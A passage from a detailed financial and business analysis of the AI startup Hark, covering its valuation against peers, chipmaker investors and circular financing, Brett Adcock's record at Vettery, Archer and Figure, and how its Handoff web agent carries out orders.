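| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion, 2025 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | About $4.5 billion | 23% |
| Hark | $700 million, May 2026 | $6 billion | 11.7% |

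The Prometheus figure comes from WilmerHale's *2026 VC Report*, which ranks the round among the largest of 2025. The valuations of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines come from press reports at the time.

Hark raised the least money of the five companies and sold the smallest known stake. Its pre-money valuation of $5.3 billion was higher than Safe Superintelligence's $4 billion or AMI Labs' $3.5 billion, although those two companies' founders are much better known as AI researchers. Hark's investors may have thought a consumer device could earn more than a research laboratory, or AI startup valuations may have risen since 2024.

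Thinking Machines is the most useful comparison because it had a product to sell three months after its round. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a service that lets developers adapt existing AI models to their own needs. In January 2026 two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI. When a company's value lies mostly in its staff, departures can erase much of that value within a week, and a liquidation preference does not prevent this.

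Safe Superintelligence still had no product in April 2025, when it raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, more than six times its valuation seven months earlier. Prometheus has probably also raised more money, since PitchBook-NVCA lists a "Prometheus Industries" among companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. AMI Labs warned at its launch that its research could take years to turn into products.

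The outcomes of older cases are clearer. HP bought most of what was left of Humane, the maker of the failed wearable device, for $116 million in February 2025, so even investors with a 1x preference could have recovered only about half of their $230 million. Inflection AI, which like Hark wanted to build a personal assistant, raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation in June 2023, a few weeks after releasing its first chatbot. Its assistant never became a large business, but its engineers were valuable to Microsoft, which hired most of the staff nine months after the funding round and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models.

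This list is a poor guide to Hark's chances because it contains only companies that people still talk about. It leaves out start-ups that raised a few hundred million dollars and quietly closed, which makes the survivors look typical. Humane is included partly because its failure was so public, which biases the list the other way. A fair test would take every company that raised, say, $500 million before having a product in a given year and track what happened to each one. Too few AI companies have done this to run that test, and most of them are too young to have a clear outcome.

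Funding statistics have the same problem. Cooley found that only 7.7% of its deals in the third quarter of 2026 were "down rounds", in which a company sells shares at a lower price than before. That figure excludes companies that could not raise money at any price. PitchBook-NVCA reports that many unicorns from the 2021 boom are still private, and that those unable to raise money since then have lost much of their value.

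A higher price in a later round is also weak evidence that the earlier price was right. The investors who valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion had no sales to examine either. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the largest AI valuations now serve as reference points for other deals, so Hark's investors may have found $6 billion reasonable partly because other investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion. If those earlier valuations were too high, Hark's probably was too.

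## Why chipmakers invest in companies that use their chips

Four of Hark's twelve named investors make chips: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Their engineers can judge a training cluster or a device prototype better than most fund managers can, so their investment is some evidence in Hark's favor. But all four are strategic investors, companies that invest partly because a start-up may help their own business. A strategic investor can lose money on the shares and still gain overall, so its participation is weaker evidence that the shares were worth $37.86 each.

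The chipmakers probably did not set the $6 billion valuation, since Parkway led the round and sells no chips. They are also not fully independent of one another, since Nvidia owned $30 billion of Intel's shares at the end of June 2026, according to Dina's (2026) *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*.

### What each chipmaker could gain

All four would like to profit from the shares themselves. Investing has become a large business for Nvidia. Its Intel stake cost $5 billion, and its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies over the six months to July. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, put the next quarter's gain at only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on holdings that Nvidia cannot easily sell.

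Nvidia makes the B200s in Hark's cluster, and its most obvious business reason to invest is future chip sales. Jensen Huang's statement in March fits this motive. He said that personal agents need "enormous compute" and that Nvidia was excited to support "Hark's work with NVIDIA accelerated computing". When Hark announced its Nvidia partnership in the summer, it quoted Nico Caprez, an Nvidia executive whose job is to expand AI infrastructure. He also talked about how much computing personal AI requires.

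Hark also uses Nvidia's software to train and run its models and keep its clusters working, along with some of Nvidia's training data. Each of these tools makes it harder to switch to another company's chips. In a call with analysts in late 2025, summarised by Alpha Spread, Nvidia's managers said that stakes in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic should deepen technical ties and spread the use of CUDA, the software programmers use to control Nvidia's chips.

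AMD sells competing data-centre chips, but Hark has not announced that it will use any. A small stake would at least make Hark more likely to consider AMD if it later wanted a second supplier. Intel's reason to invest is less clear. It makes general-purpose processors for data centres and personal computers, and it wants to manufacture chips that other companies design. It could therefore supply Hark in several ways, but it is not the natural choice for any of them.

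Qualcomm is best known for chips in phones and wearable devices, and its main interest in Hark is probably the planned hardware. Chipmakers compete for "design wins", in which a device maker builds a product around a particular chip. Replacing that chip later usually means redesigning the circuit board and rewriting software, so the winner tends to supply every unit until the next version. Qualcomm already supplies the chip for Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. If Hark sold seven million devices, as many as Meta's smart glasses in 2025, and paid an assumed $50 for each chip, the supplier would receive $350 million, less than 1% of Qualcomm's revenue of about $44 billion in its 2025 financial year. A design win with Hark would matter to Qualcomm only if the device sold in numbers closer to those of a phone.

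Nvidia also has some interest in devices. In June 2026 it introduced chips for personal computers that can run AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang described an agent that "understands you" and can see its user, which is similar to Hark's pitch. Intel and AMD have their own PC businesses to protect, and their shares fell by more than 3% on the day of Nvidia's announcement. But only $7.2 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July came from outside data centres, so data-centre chips are still the more likely reason for its stake.

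An investment can also give a chipmaker early knowledge of what a company is building. Hark has told the public almost nothing about its hardware, and chips take years to design, so learning what a battery-powered assistant must do could be worth more than the profit on a small stake. This would help Qualcomm most, and perhaps Intel and AMD. But it is unclear how much they learn as shareholders. Start-ups commonly send their larger investors financial accounts, but seeing engineering plans usually requires a separate agreement, which a chipmaker could also get as a supplier.

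The four companies had overlapping reasons to invest, but they cannot all win the same business. A device needs one main processor, and a company of Hark's size is unlikely to train its models on three kinds of chip. It is therefore more likely that most of the four invested as a cheap way to benefit if Hark succeeds than that each had already settled on a role in its products.

The investment was cheap for Nvidia. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, according to Osmonbekov. The whole Hark round was 1.2% of that, and Nvidia was one of twelve investors. At this pace, its standard for investing cannot be very strict. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, describes $17.5 billion put into private companies and infrastructure funds,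 "primarily to support early‑stage startups", and warns that those start-ups may never make a profit.

### How invested money can return as revenue

The same annual report says that these investments include AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products, either directly or through cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power. Critics call this circular investment, because some of the money can come back to Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia put $50 million into a start-up like Hark:

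1. Nvidia pays $50 million and receives shares.
2. The start-up adds the money to what other investors have paid and rents a cluster from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company uses the rent, or a loan that it gets on the strength of the rental contract, to pay for Nvidia's chips.
4. Nvidia counts the chip sale as revenue. It counts the $50 million as an asset rather than an expense, so the investment reduces its profit only if the shares lose value.

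When Nvidia invests in a company that buys its chips, the effect resembles selling some of the chips for shares instead of cash. The chips exist and Nvidia owns the shares, but if the shares turn out to be worthless, Nvidia has in effect given its customer a discount while reporting the full price as revenue.

Nvidia's accounting can also make the investment look good temporarily. Nvidia generally values a stake in a private company at what it paid, and changes that value when someone buys similar shares at a different price or when the company is clearly in trouble. If Hark raised more money at a higher valuation, Nvidia could record a gain without selling anything.

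The amounts depend on the size of the cluster and the price of the chips, and Hark has disclosed neither. Take 4,000 B200s at an assumed rent of $4 an hour each:

4,000 chips × $4 × 8,760 hours ≈ $140 million a year

At $4 an hour, the annual bill would be $140 million, a fifth of the $700 million round. Each $1 increase in the hourly price would add $35 million a year, so the bill would be $105 million at $3 and $210 million at $6.

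Most of this money does not reach Nvidia. In March 2024 Huang told CNBC that chips of the B200's generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. At the higher price, the cloud company would pay Nvidia $160 million for 4,000 of them. If it used them for four years, the chips would cost it $40 million a year, or 29% of the rent. The other $100 million would cover buildings, electricity, the rest of the equipment, interest and the cloud company's own profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, of 74.8% for the quarter to October.

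| | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent that the start-up pays | $140 million | $561 million |
| Nvidia's revenue from the chips | $40 million | $160 million |
| Nvidia's gross profit on them | $30 million | $120 million |

Rent for chips usually falls as they age, so the four-year total is probably too high unless the contract fixes the price. Nvidia's share could also be larger than in the table, because under some of its newer agreements with cloud companies it receives part of their rental income as well as the price of the chips. It is not known whether Hark rents from one of those companies.

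In this example, Nvidia could lose its whole $50 million investment and still be $70 million ahead on the cluster, while a venture fund that lost the same investment would be down $50 million. A chipmaker can therefore reasonably pay a price that would be too high for a fund.

But the calculation includes a sale that Nvidia would probably have made without the investment. Hark announced its B200 deal two months before the round, and while AI chips are scarce, any chip Hark does not rent will go to another customer. New customers may matter more to Nvidia later, when supply catches up with demand or when its largest customers move more work to their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do.

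The example is also tiny by Nvidia's standards. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, or $160 million about every three hours. If Nvidia invested in Hark to sell chips, it must have had a much larger Hark in mind.

### The dispute over circular investment

The wider argument is about far larger investments. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. By then, Fortune (2025) reported, investors were asking whether AI services would ever earn enough to justify the spending on them.

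The deals have continued in 2026. Dina reported that Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI laboratories. This included $30 billion into OpenAI in February, far less than the $100 billion originally planned. Nvidia also put $2 billion each into CoreWeave and Nebius, cloud companies that buy its chips. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years and that will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

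AMD does the reverse, giving its customers warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a set price. OpenAI and Meta each received warrants in return for agreeing to buy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD (2026) told analysts that Meta's warrant covers up to 160 million shares and would "strategically align the interests of both companies". If OpenAI and Meta use their warrants in full, they could together own about a sixth of AMD. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reported that AMD recorded a cost of $1.1 billion for the warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries began. The warrants work as a discount that grows if AMD's share price rises, and AMD doesn't have to pay for it in cash.

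A common objection is that chipmakers are creating their own demand, so their sales make AI look more popular than it is. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a "really cynical" observer could say this of Nvidia, though he also thought shareholders had rewarded the company for its spending. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, called Nvidia's investments overreaching. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, describes the arrangement as a "flywheel". She and the critics seem to be describing the same cycle of investment and chip sales, but they disagree about whether it would continue without Nvidia's money.

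Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October was about $294 billion, and the $58.1 billion it spent on shares equalled about 20% of that. Some of the money went to suppliers and other companies that buy few of its chips, so it cannot all have come back as sales. Even if it had, four-fifths of Nvidia's revenue would have come from elsewhere. The largest cloud and internet companies, which have large incomes of their own, accounted for 55% of its data-centre sales in the quarter to July. These figures make it hard to believe the strong version of the objection, that AI demand is mostly an illusion.

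A weaker version of the argument about circular investment still holds. Each dollar Nvidia invests can lead other investors and lenders to add several more, and a guarantee from Nvidia can make a purchase possible without Nvidia paying anything at first. The largest cloud companies also buy chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of sales that depends on Nvidia's support could therefore exceed 20%, though nobody outside these companies can measure it well. Rapid growth in chip sales does not rule this out, because circular investment would also produce it. It would be more informative to know whether the AI companies' own customers pay them enough to cover the cost of the chips.

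The other objection is that these ties would make a downturn worse. If spending on AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips while its investments lost value, so in Kisner's words it is "double exposed". Its holdings in other companies reached $109.7 billion in October, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). About 60% of that was in holdings with no ready market, mostly private companies. The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that growing links among AI companies, and between them and lenders, could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans.

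### Why suppliers finance customers, and how it went wrong in telecoms

Suppliers financed their customers long before AI. General Motors set up a lending company in 1919 so people could buy its cars on credit, and aircraft makers have often helped airlines pay for planes. This can benefit both sides. The supplier knows what its product is worth, can often take it back and resell it, and may understand a young customer's plans better than a bank does. Nvidia makes a similar case, writing that many AI companies are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

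People who warn about such investments usually cite the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Makers of network equipment lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment, a practice called vendor financing. By 2000 Lucent, a large American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. Its lending included up to $2 billion for Winstar, a start-up that built wireless networks for office buildings.

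Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and its trustee sued Lucent. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment that made Lucent return about $188 million, which Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed. The courts found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment early so that Lucent could report higher sales. Lucent's shares fell from more than $80 in late 1999 to less than $1 in 2002. Bad loans caused only part of the fall, because orders from healthy customers also collapsed, but the loans had made Lucent's earlier growth look safer than it was.

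Nvidia is in a much better position than Lucent was. In the six months to July, it generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and equipment), whereas Lucent was short of cash even before many of its customers failed. Nvidia has also mostly bought shares rather than made loans. A start-up does not have to repay shareholders on a fixed date, so a share purchase cannot push it into bankruptcy as a loan can.

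Nvidia's guarantees are more like Lucent's commitments. The guarantees came to $118 billion by October, about a third of Nvidia's revenue over the previous four quarters, while Lucent's $8 billion was about a quarter of its annual sales. Most of Nvidia's total is for the Ohio site, where the guarantees start in phases from Nvidia's 2029 financial year and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The risk is therefore some years away, but it depends heavily on one customer.

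Hark's failure would barely affect Nvidia, but a general fall in AI spending could hurt Hark badly, because chipmakers would have less money to invest just when Hark might need another funding round. Its four chipmaker shareholders give it less protection than four investors from unrelated industries would, since the same downturn would hit them all.

### Whether Nvidia's stake secures chips for Hark

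The Next Web claimed, without offering evidence of special terms, that Hark can worry less about chip supply because Nvidia and AMD are shareholders. If that is true, the round is worth more to Hark than $700 million, because a start-up that gets the newest chips six months before its rivals can train a better model sooner. Neither Hark nor any of the chipmakers has published a supply agreement, and nobody has disclosed how much each of the four invested.

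CoreWeave is the best evidence that investment from Nvidia brings early access to its chips. It received $2 billion from Nvidia and, according to TechRadar, expected to be among the first cloud providers with the newer Vera Rubin systems. Thinking Machines Lab also received what Nvidia called a "significant investment" as part of a deal for at least one gigawatt of the same systems. Investment and early access do seem to go together, but CoreWeave was already one of Nvidia's closest partners and plans more than five gigawatts of capacity by 2030, so it would probably have received the systems early even without the investment.

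Nvidia denies that ownership affects supply. In September 2025, after the OpenAI announcement, it told Reuters that every customer would remain a priority "with or without any equity stake". Nvidia has good reason to say this, because favouring companies it partly owns could anger other customers and attract scrutiny from competition regulators. Hark's history gives the denial some support, because Hark signed for thousands of B200s before the May round.

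Hark's partnership with Nvidia, announced after the round, is vague, though it looks like stronger evidence. The Thinking Machines announcement included a minimum quantity and a target of early the following year for the first systems. Hark gave neither for its "gigawatt-scale" capacity and did not explain who would pay. That matters because, based on Nvidia's figures for the Ohio site, one gigawatt would cost between $19 billion and $47 billion, and even the lower figure is 27 times what Hark raised in May. The range is wide because Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion but does not make clear whether that covers 4.25 gigawatts or about eight.

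Hark could rent the computing capacity and pay over many years, but a cloud company would have to trust Hark to keep paying, or ask another company, such as Nvidia, to guarantee the rent. Money may therefore limit Hark's computing more than the supply of chips does. Even if Nvidia favoured companies it owns shares in, Hark would still compete for chips with OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, where Nvidia is also a shareholder.

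## Brett Adcock's record and his other companies

Hark had no product for investors to judge in May, so Adcock's record was much of their evidence. He co-founded the recruitment website Vettery and the aircraft company Archer, then founded Figure in 2022. He also started Cover, a security company that aims to use AI to prevent school shootings, but too little is known about its results to count them for or against him.

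### Vettery

Adcock and his business partner Adam Goldstein launched Vettery in 2014 to match employers with candidates in technology, sales and finance. More than 4,000 employers were using it when the Swiss staffing company Adecco bought it in February 2018. Adecco Group (2018) did not disclose the terms. Later accounts give the price as $100 million or, in a profile on cur.at, $110 million.

Adecco's accounts support the lower figure. Adecco Group's *Continued Growth and Strategic Progress in Q1 2018* (2018) lists a cash outflow of €77 million for Vettery, about $95 million at the exchange rate of the time. That amount covers only one quarter, so later payments could explain the higher figures, as could cash that Vettery already held.

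In 2020 Adecco used Vettery to buy Hired, a rival that had raised $130 million, and Hired later absorbed Vettery. Adecco merged Hired into LHH, another of its recruitment businesses, in June 2024, according to Staffing Industry Analysts' *Adecco incorporating Hired into LHH business* (2024).

None of that hurt Vettery's original owners, who had sold for cash after about four years. Adcock had built something that customers paid for, and in May Hark could not show that it had done the same. But Vettery sold for less than a sixth of what Hark raised in its Series A, and its customers were companies filling jobs, so the sale is weak evidence that he can make a device ordinary people want.

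### Archer Aviation

Adcock and Goldstein started Archer in 2018 to build electric air taxis, which take off vertically and carry a few passengers over a city. Archer went public in September 2021 by merging with a publicly traded shell company. Accounts of its valuation differ because the two companies agreed on $2.7 billion in February 2021 and cut that to $1.7 billion in July.

At the time, Archer planned to start carrying passengers in 2024. Adcock stopped being co-chief executive in April 2022, seven months after the listing, and Goldstein has run the company since. By then Archer had flown only a test aircraft. It unveiled Midnight, the model it now hopes to put into service, that November. The Next Web's remark that Adcock had "shipped hardware" at Archer therefore gives him too much credit.

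Archer is at least two years behind its original plan, though it is still making progress. In its first-quarter results, Archer (2026) said it was the first company of its kind to finish the third of the US Federal Aviation Administration's four certification phases. In its 2025 results, it had aimed to begin passenger flights in 2026. According to Archer's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it was preparing to begin operations "later this year" under a White House pilot programme that allows some flights before full certification.

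Archer has delivered few aircraft. It told analysts in late 2025 that it had sent one to Abu Dhabi for testing and received a seven-figure dollar sum, according to StatementDog's *Archer Aviation Inc (ACHR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Its cash fell from about $2 billion at the end of 2025 to $1.6 billion six months later. At that rate the money would last another two years. Archer has since agreed to take over three companies from Boeing.

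Investors in the shell company had paid $10 a share. In November 2025 Archer sold new shares at $8, so anyone who had held on since the listing was down 20%, while the American stock market had risen by about half. Some competitors did much worse. Lilium, a German company that listed in the same month as Archer, became insolvent, and Archer bought its 300 patents for $21 million.

It is hard to say how much of this to attribute to Adcock. He helped raise Archer's money and hire its team, which shows that he can finance a very difficult hardware project. But he left before most of the delays, and before the company had to certify, manufacture or sell anything.

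### Figure's rise to $39 billion

Figure is a better test of Adcock's record because he has run it from the start. In February 2024 it raised $675 million at a $2.6 billion valuation from investors that included Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Jeff Bezos. In September 2025 it raised more than $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation, 15 times the valuation about 19 months earlier. OODA Loop reports that Parkway, which later led Hark's round, also led this one.

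The early investors have made enormous gains on paper. But Figure's shares, unlike Archer's, do not trade publicly, and their 2025 price came from a round with an unusual structure. 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, retells an October 2026 investigation by Forbes, which found that the term sheet set aside $1.2 billion of a planned $1.5 billion for Parkway and Align Ventures. Neither firm had enough assets to buy that much, so they set up pools of outside money to invest in Figure alone. Align accepted contributions as small as $100,000.

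Such pools are legal and common, but their managers typically earn fees and a cut of any profit, while contributors bear most of the loss if the company fails. A manager therefore has less reason to bargain hard over the price than a firm investing its own fund. Align is also one of Hark's twelve investors. Nobody has reported whether Align and Parkway used such pools to buy their Hark shares. If they did, Parkway's agreement to a $6 billion valuation is weaker evidence of Hark's value than a lead investor's judgement usually is.

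Figure's valuation may rise again. Forbes reported that the company was raising billions more in an extension of its 2025 round, though Figure would not confirm this.

### What Figure's robots have done

At a company meeting in November 2026, Adcock said that Figure had made its 1,000th Figure 03, the current model, at a cost 90% below the previous model's. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, also reported that Figure had more than $2 billion in cash and had finished designing the next model.

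It is less clear how many of these robots do useful work for customers. Adcock said the same month that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its own campus, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). That suggests most of the robots are there for testing and collecting data. Figure's named customers include BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands, but it has published few numbers about its work for them.

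Adcock has often been too optimistic about timing. New Atlas reported an early goal of having humanoids do useful commercial work by 2024. That year he told TIME that Figure 02, the previous model, could perform 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, the robot went on to do mainly one task, loading metal parts for welding.

Adcock's claims about the BMW work have met the most resistance. He had publicly described a fleet of robots carrying out whole operations at the factory. In April 2025, Del Rey (2025) questioned this account in Fortune, and Adcock responded by threatening to sue for defamation. BMW said one robot worked at a time, with another on site to take over while the first recharged.

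The dispute resumed after Figure released a video in June 2026 that showed four robots in the factory. 周 writes that BMW told Forbes that only one of them had done the work, and that Figure had sent five to ten employees to help with the filming. BMW did confirm that Figure's robots had moved about 90,000 parts and helped produce tens of thousands of cars.

Figure's own numbers fit BMW's account better than Adcock's. In November 2025, Figure reported about 1,250 hours of work over the whole project, in ten-hour shifts. One robot would need 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, to work that long, whereas a fleet would have done it in a few weeks.

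The robot did a real job at BMW, but Adcock exaggerated how many robots there were. Hark's investors probably relied on private demonstrations. Going by the BMW case, they could reasonably have believed that Hark's software could do what they saw it do, but they had less reason to believe claims about how reliably or widely it worked.

Adcock's quarrel with Elon Musk in November 2026 was about the same problem. Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a competing robot, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could not find an apple after someone moved the table. Modern Robotics recounts that Adcock replied five days later with a video of less than a minute in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple and can still find it after the table is moved. He said the robot had done this by itself and without training for it.

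The clip addresses Musk's example but not his complaint, because viewers cannot know how many attempts came before it. Figure had published much more useful evidence in September, when it reported testing its robots in 30 homes around San Francisco where they had not trained. They completed 237 of 420 tasks, or 56%. No outsider has checked the result, but Figure probably would not have published that success rate if it only wanted to impress people.

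A success rate of 56% is still far from what Adcock hopes for, which is a Figure robot that can do several hours of chores in an unfamiliar home by about May 2027. He stressed that he could not guarantee it. If each chore had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would complete three in a row only 18% of the time. Hark's assistant has the same problem with any errand that takes many steps.

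### The safety lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says he warned executives, including Adcock, that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His central claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), is that Figure dismissed his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, then fired him for raising them.

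According to the complaint, Adcock asked Gruendel in early 2025 what it would take to put robots in homes. Gruendel drew up a plan focused on detecting people and animals so the robots would not hit them, and Adcock stopped replying to his messages about it. According to MEXC, Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed investors a safety plan and later "gutted" it. He is asking for damages and a jury trial.

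Figure says that it fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods". The claims had not gone to trial by early December 2026, and fired employees have a reason to present their dismissal as retaliation. The firing came in September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his most direct safety complaints. That timing makes retaliation more plausible, but an employee can perform poorly and also raise safety concerns.

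Gruendel's claim about investors bears most directly on Hark's funding. If a jury accepted it, outsiders would have reason to doubt what another of Adcock's companies told investors in private. A company whose assistant has access to people's accounts also needs someone inside it who can delay a release that isn't safe enough. Gruendel's other claims, if true, would suggest that this is difficult at a company Adcock runs.

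### Whether past success predicts the next success

Founders who have succeeded once do better on average than others. The best-known evidence is *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2010), which followed American start-ups that raised venture capital in the 1980s and 1990s and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders with one success had about a 30% chance of another, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before.

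Part of the advantage came from choosing the right industry at the right time. In the sample, 52% of the computer companies started in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those started in 1985. Founders who picked a good year once tended to do so again. Adcock seems to have this skill, since he entered air taxis and humanoid robots shortly before investors became enthusiastic about each.

The study's definition of success includes Archer's listing, although people who bought in at $10 lost money, and excludes the sale of Vettery, which paid its owners in cash. The study also suggests that success partly leads to more success, because staff, suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder with a good record. That helps Hark whether or not Adcock is unusually skilled.

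Experience in the same industry matters too. Azoulay and colleagues reported in a 2018 summary of their research for Harvard Business Review that founders who had worked for at least three years in their start-up's narrow industry were 85% more likely to build a very successful company than founders with no relevant experience. Adcock has changed industry with each new company. He has learned a lot about cameras, batteries and AI models at Figure, but neither he nor Figure has sold a consumer gadget.

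Even a generous reading of this research does not come close to justifying Hark's price. An increase from 20% to 30% multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. If an otherwise similar company had a 2% chance of reaching $100 billion, a founder with Adcock's record would raise that to 3%. The May investors need about 10% to break even in the simple calculation given earlier. The multiplier could be larger for a $100 billion outcome, because the studies measured much more modest successes, but it would have to be five to raise 2% to 10%.

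### How Hark and Figure are tied

Adcock is chief executive of both Hark and Figure, and he runs Hark from an office close to Figure's in San Jose. Nine of Hark's twelve investors had also backed Figure. Parkway, Align, Nvidia, Brookfield, Intel Capital, Qualcomm, Salesforce and Tamarack Global took part in Figure's 2025 round, and ARK Invest had joined in 2024.

Nine of the investors already knew Adcock, which affects how much weight the list of famous names deserves as evidence. They had seen him work, so they had more to go on than his press releases. But they did not each discover Hark independently, and their gains on Figure depend partly on his reputation, so they had a reason to help his next company look successful. Of the four chipmakers, only AMD seems to have been new to him.

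Hark can benefit from having Figure next door. Figure already knows how to buy cameras, microphones and batteries in quantity, and it runs a factory. A home robot and a personal assistant both have to understand speech, recognise what is around them and remember what their owner wants. Some press reports say Figure's robots use Hark's models, which would let Hark test them with people before its own device exists. Figure says its own model, Helix, controls the robots' movements, so if the robots do use Hark's models, it is probably for conversation.

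The same overlap creates conflicts of interest. Adcock owned about half of Figure in 2024, according to Forbes, and his stake in Hark is not public. Suppose that he now owns 45% of Figure and 70% of Hark, and that Figure pays Hark $10 million for a model worth $6 million:

- Adcock loses $1.8 million through his Figure shares and gains $2.8 million through his Hark shares
- Figure's other shareholders lose $2.2 million
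- Hark's other shareholders gain $1.2 million

Adcock comes out $1 million ahead on a deal that is bad for Figure. If he owned a larger stake in Figure than in Hark, he would gain by setting the price too low instead. Lending engineers from one company to the other for free has the same effect. Payments from Figure would also give Hark revenue that doesn't show outside demand, as in the circular deals between chipmakers and their customers.

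Computing power could be a harder conflict, because both companies want Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September 2026 Figure agreed to an initial $3.5 billion computing deal with the cloud company Nscale. The deal could grow to 100,000 of those chips from the second half of 2027. Adcock has said "the world ran out of compute" that month. If he is right, he may have to decide which of his companies gets a cluster first. Figure will also need much more money to pay for its deal, and the investors it shares with Hark are the obvious people to ask.

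Musk has already faced this problem. CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send thousands of chips reserved for Tesla to his social network X instead. Tesla shareholders sued him that month, arguing that he had started his AI company xAI at Tesla's expense and moved staff and chips to it.

Companies have standard ways to handle such conflicts. Most American start-ups are incorporated in Delaware, where a company can safely do business with another firm its chief executive owns if directors with no stake in the deal approve it after full disclosure. Founders can also get permission in advance to pursue projects that might otherwise belong to the first company. Adcock at least told Figure's employees and investors about Hark in his 2025 memo, before the public knew of it.

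Neither Hark nor Figure has published an agreement on sharing staff, models, data or chips, or said who would approve one. Private companies rarely do, so this is not suspicious in itself. Gregg Hill, who sits on Figure's board, co-founded Parkway, which has invested in both companies. He has good reason to want both to prosper, but he would not be a neutral judge of a contract between them.

The companies also share Adcock's time. Forbes estimated his fortune at $23 billion in October 2026. Hark's pre-money valuation in May was $5.3 billion, and part of that belongs to staff and earlier investors, so Hark makes up less than a quarter of his wealth. If Hark and Figure were in trouble at the same time, he would have more to lose at Figure.

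## Handoff, Hark's web agent, and its test results

Hark previewed Handoff on 5 August 2026, eleven weeks after it announced the funding round, giving outsiders their first evidence about its technology. Handoff is a computer-use agent, which operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing, as a person does. So far it works only in a web browser, where 74.9% of computer use takes place, according to internal research that Hark (2026) cited in its press release. Hark opened a waiting list the same day, and Handoff is now part of Hark Pro, the assistant Hark released in October.

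### How Handoff carries out an order

One of Hark's own examples is ordering dinner on the delivery service DoorDash. Suppose a user asks for a vegetable curry from a nearby restaurant for less than $20:

1. Hark starts a virtual computer, a software imitation of a separate machine. It runs on Hark's servers and has its own browser and files.
2. The browser opens DoorDash, using the account that the user has connected.
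3. The model receives an image of the page along with its structure, the underlying code that marks which parts are buttons, links and text boxes.
4. The model chooses one action, such as clicking on the search box.
5. The virtual computer carries out the click and sends the model the new state of the page. If the cursor is now in the search box, the model can type "curry". If a pop-up has covered the page, it has to close that first.
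6. The last three steps repeat until DoorDash confirms the order or the agent gets stuck.

Software normally places an order through an API, a channel that a website provides for other programs. This is faster and more reliable than clicking. But few websites have a public API, as VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product* notes, while Handoff can in principle use any site that a person can. Mehta's *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* lists Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn among the sites without official APIs that Hark says Handoff can use.

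The drawback is that even a simple errand takes many steps, some of them difficult. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) reports that web agents often have trouble with date pickers and nested filters, which booking a flight requires.

Adcock demonstrated Handoff in a video where it put together a bouquet of the flowers a user requested, plus "some of the florist's choice". Mehta pointed out that the video showed only part of the process, so viewers could not tell how well Handoff worked.

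### Next actions and next tokens

Hark says its model differs from a large language model because it predicts the next action instead of the next token. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and language models write by predicting one token after another.

Predicting actions is less different from predicting tokens than it sounds, because actions can be written as text. A click, for example, can be the word "click" followed by two numbers for a screen position. A language model can produce that text one token at a time, and ordinary software then moves the pointer.

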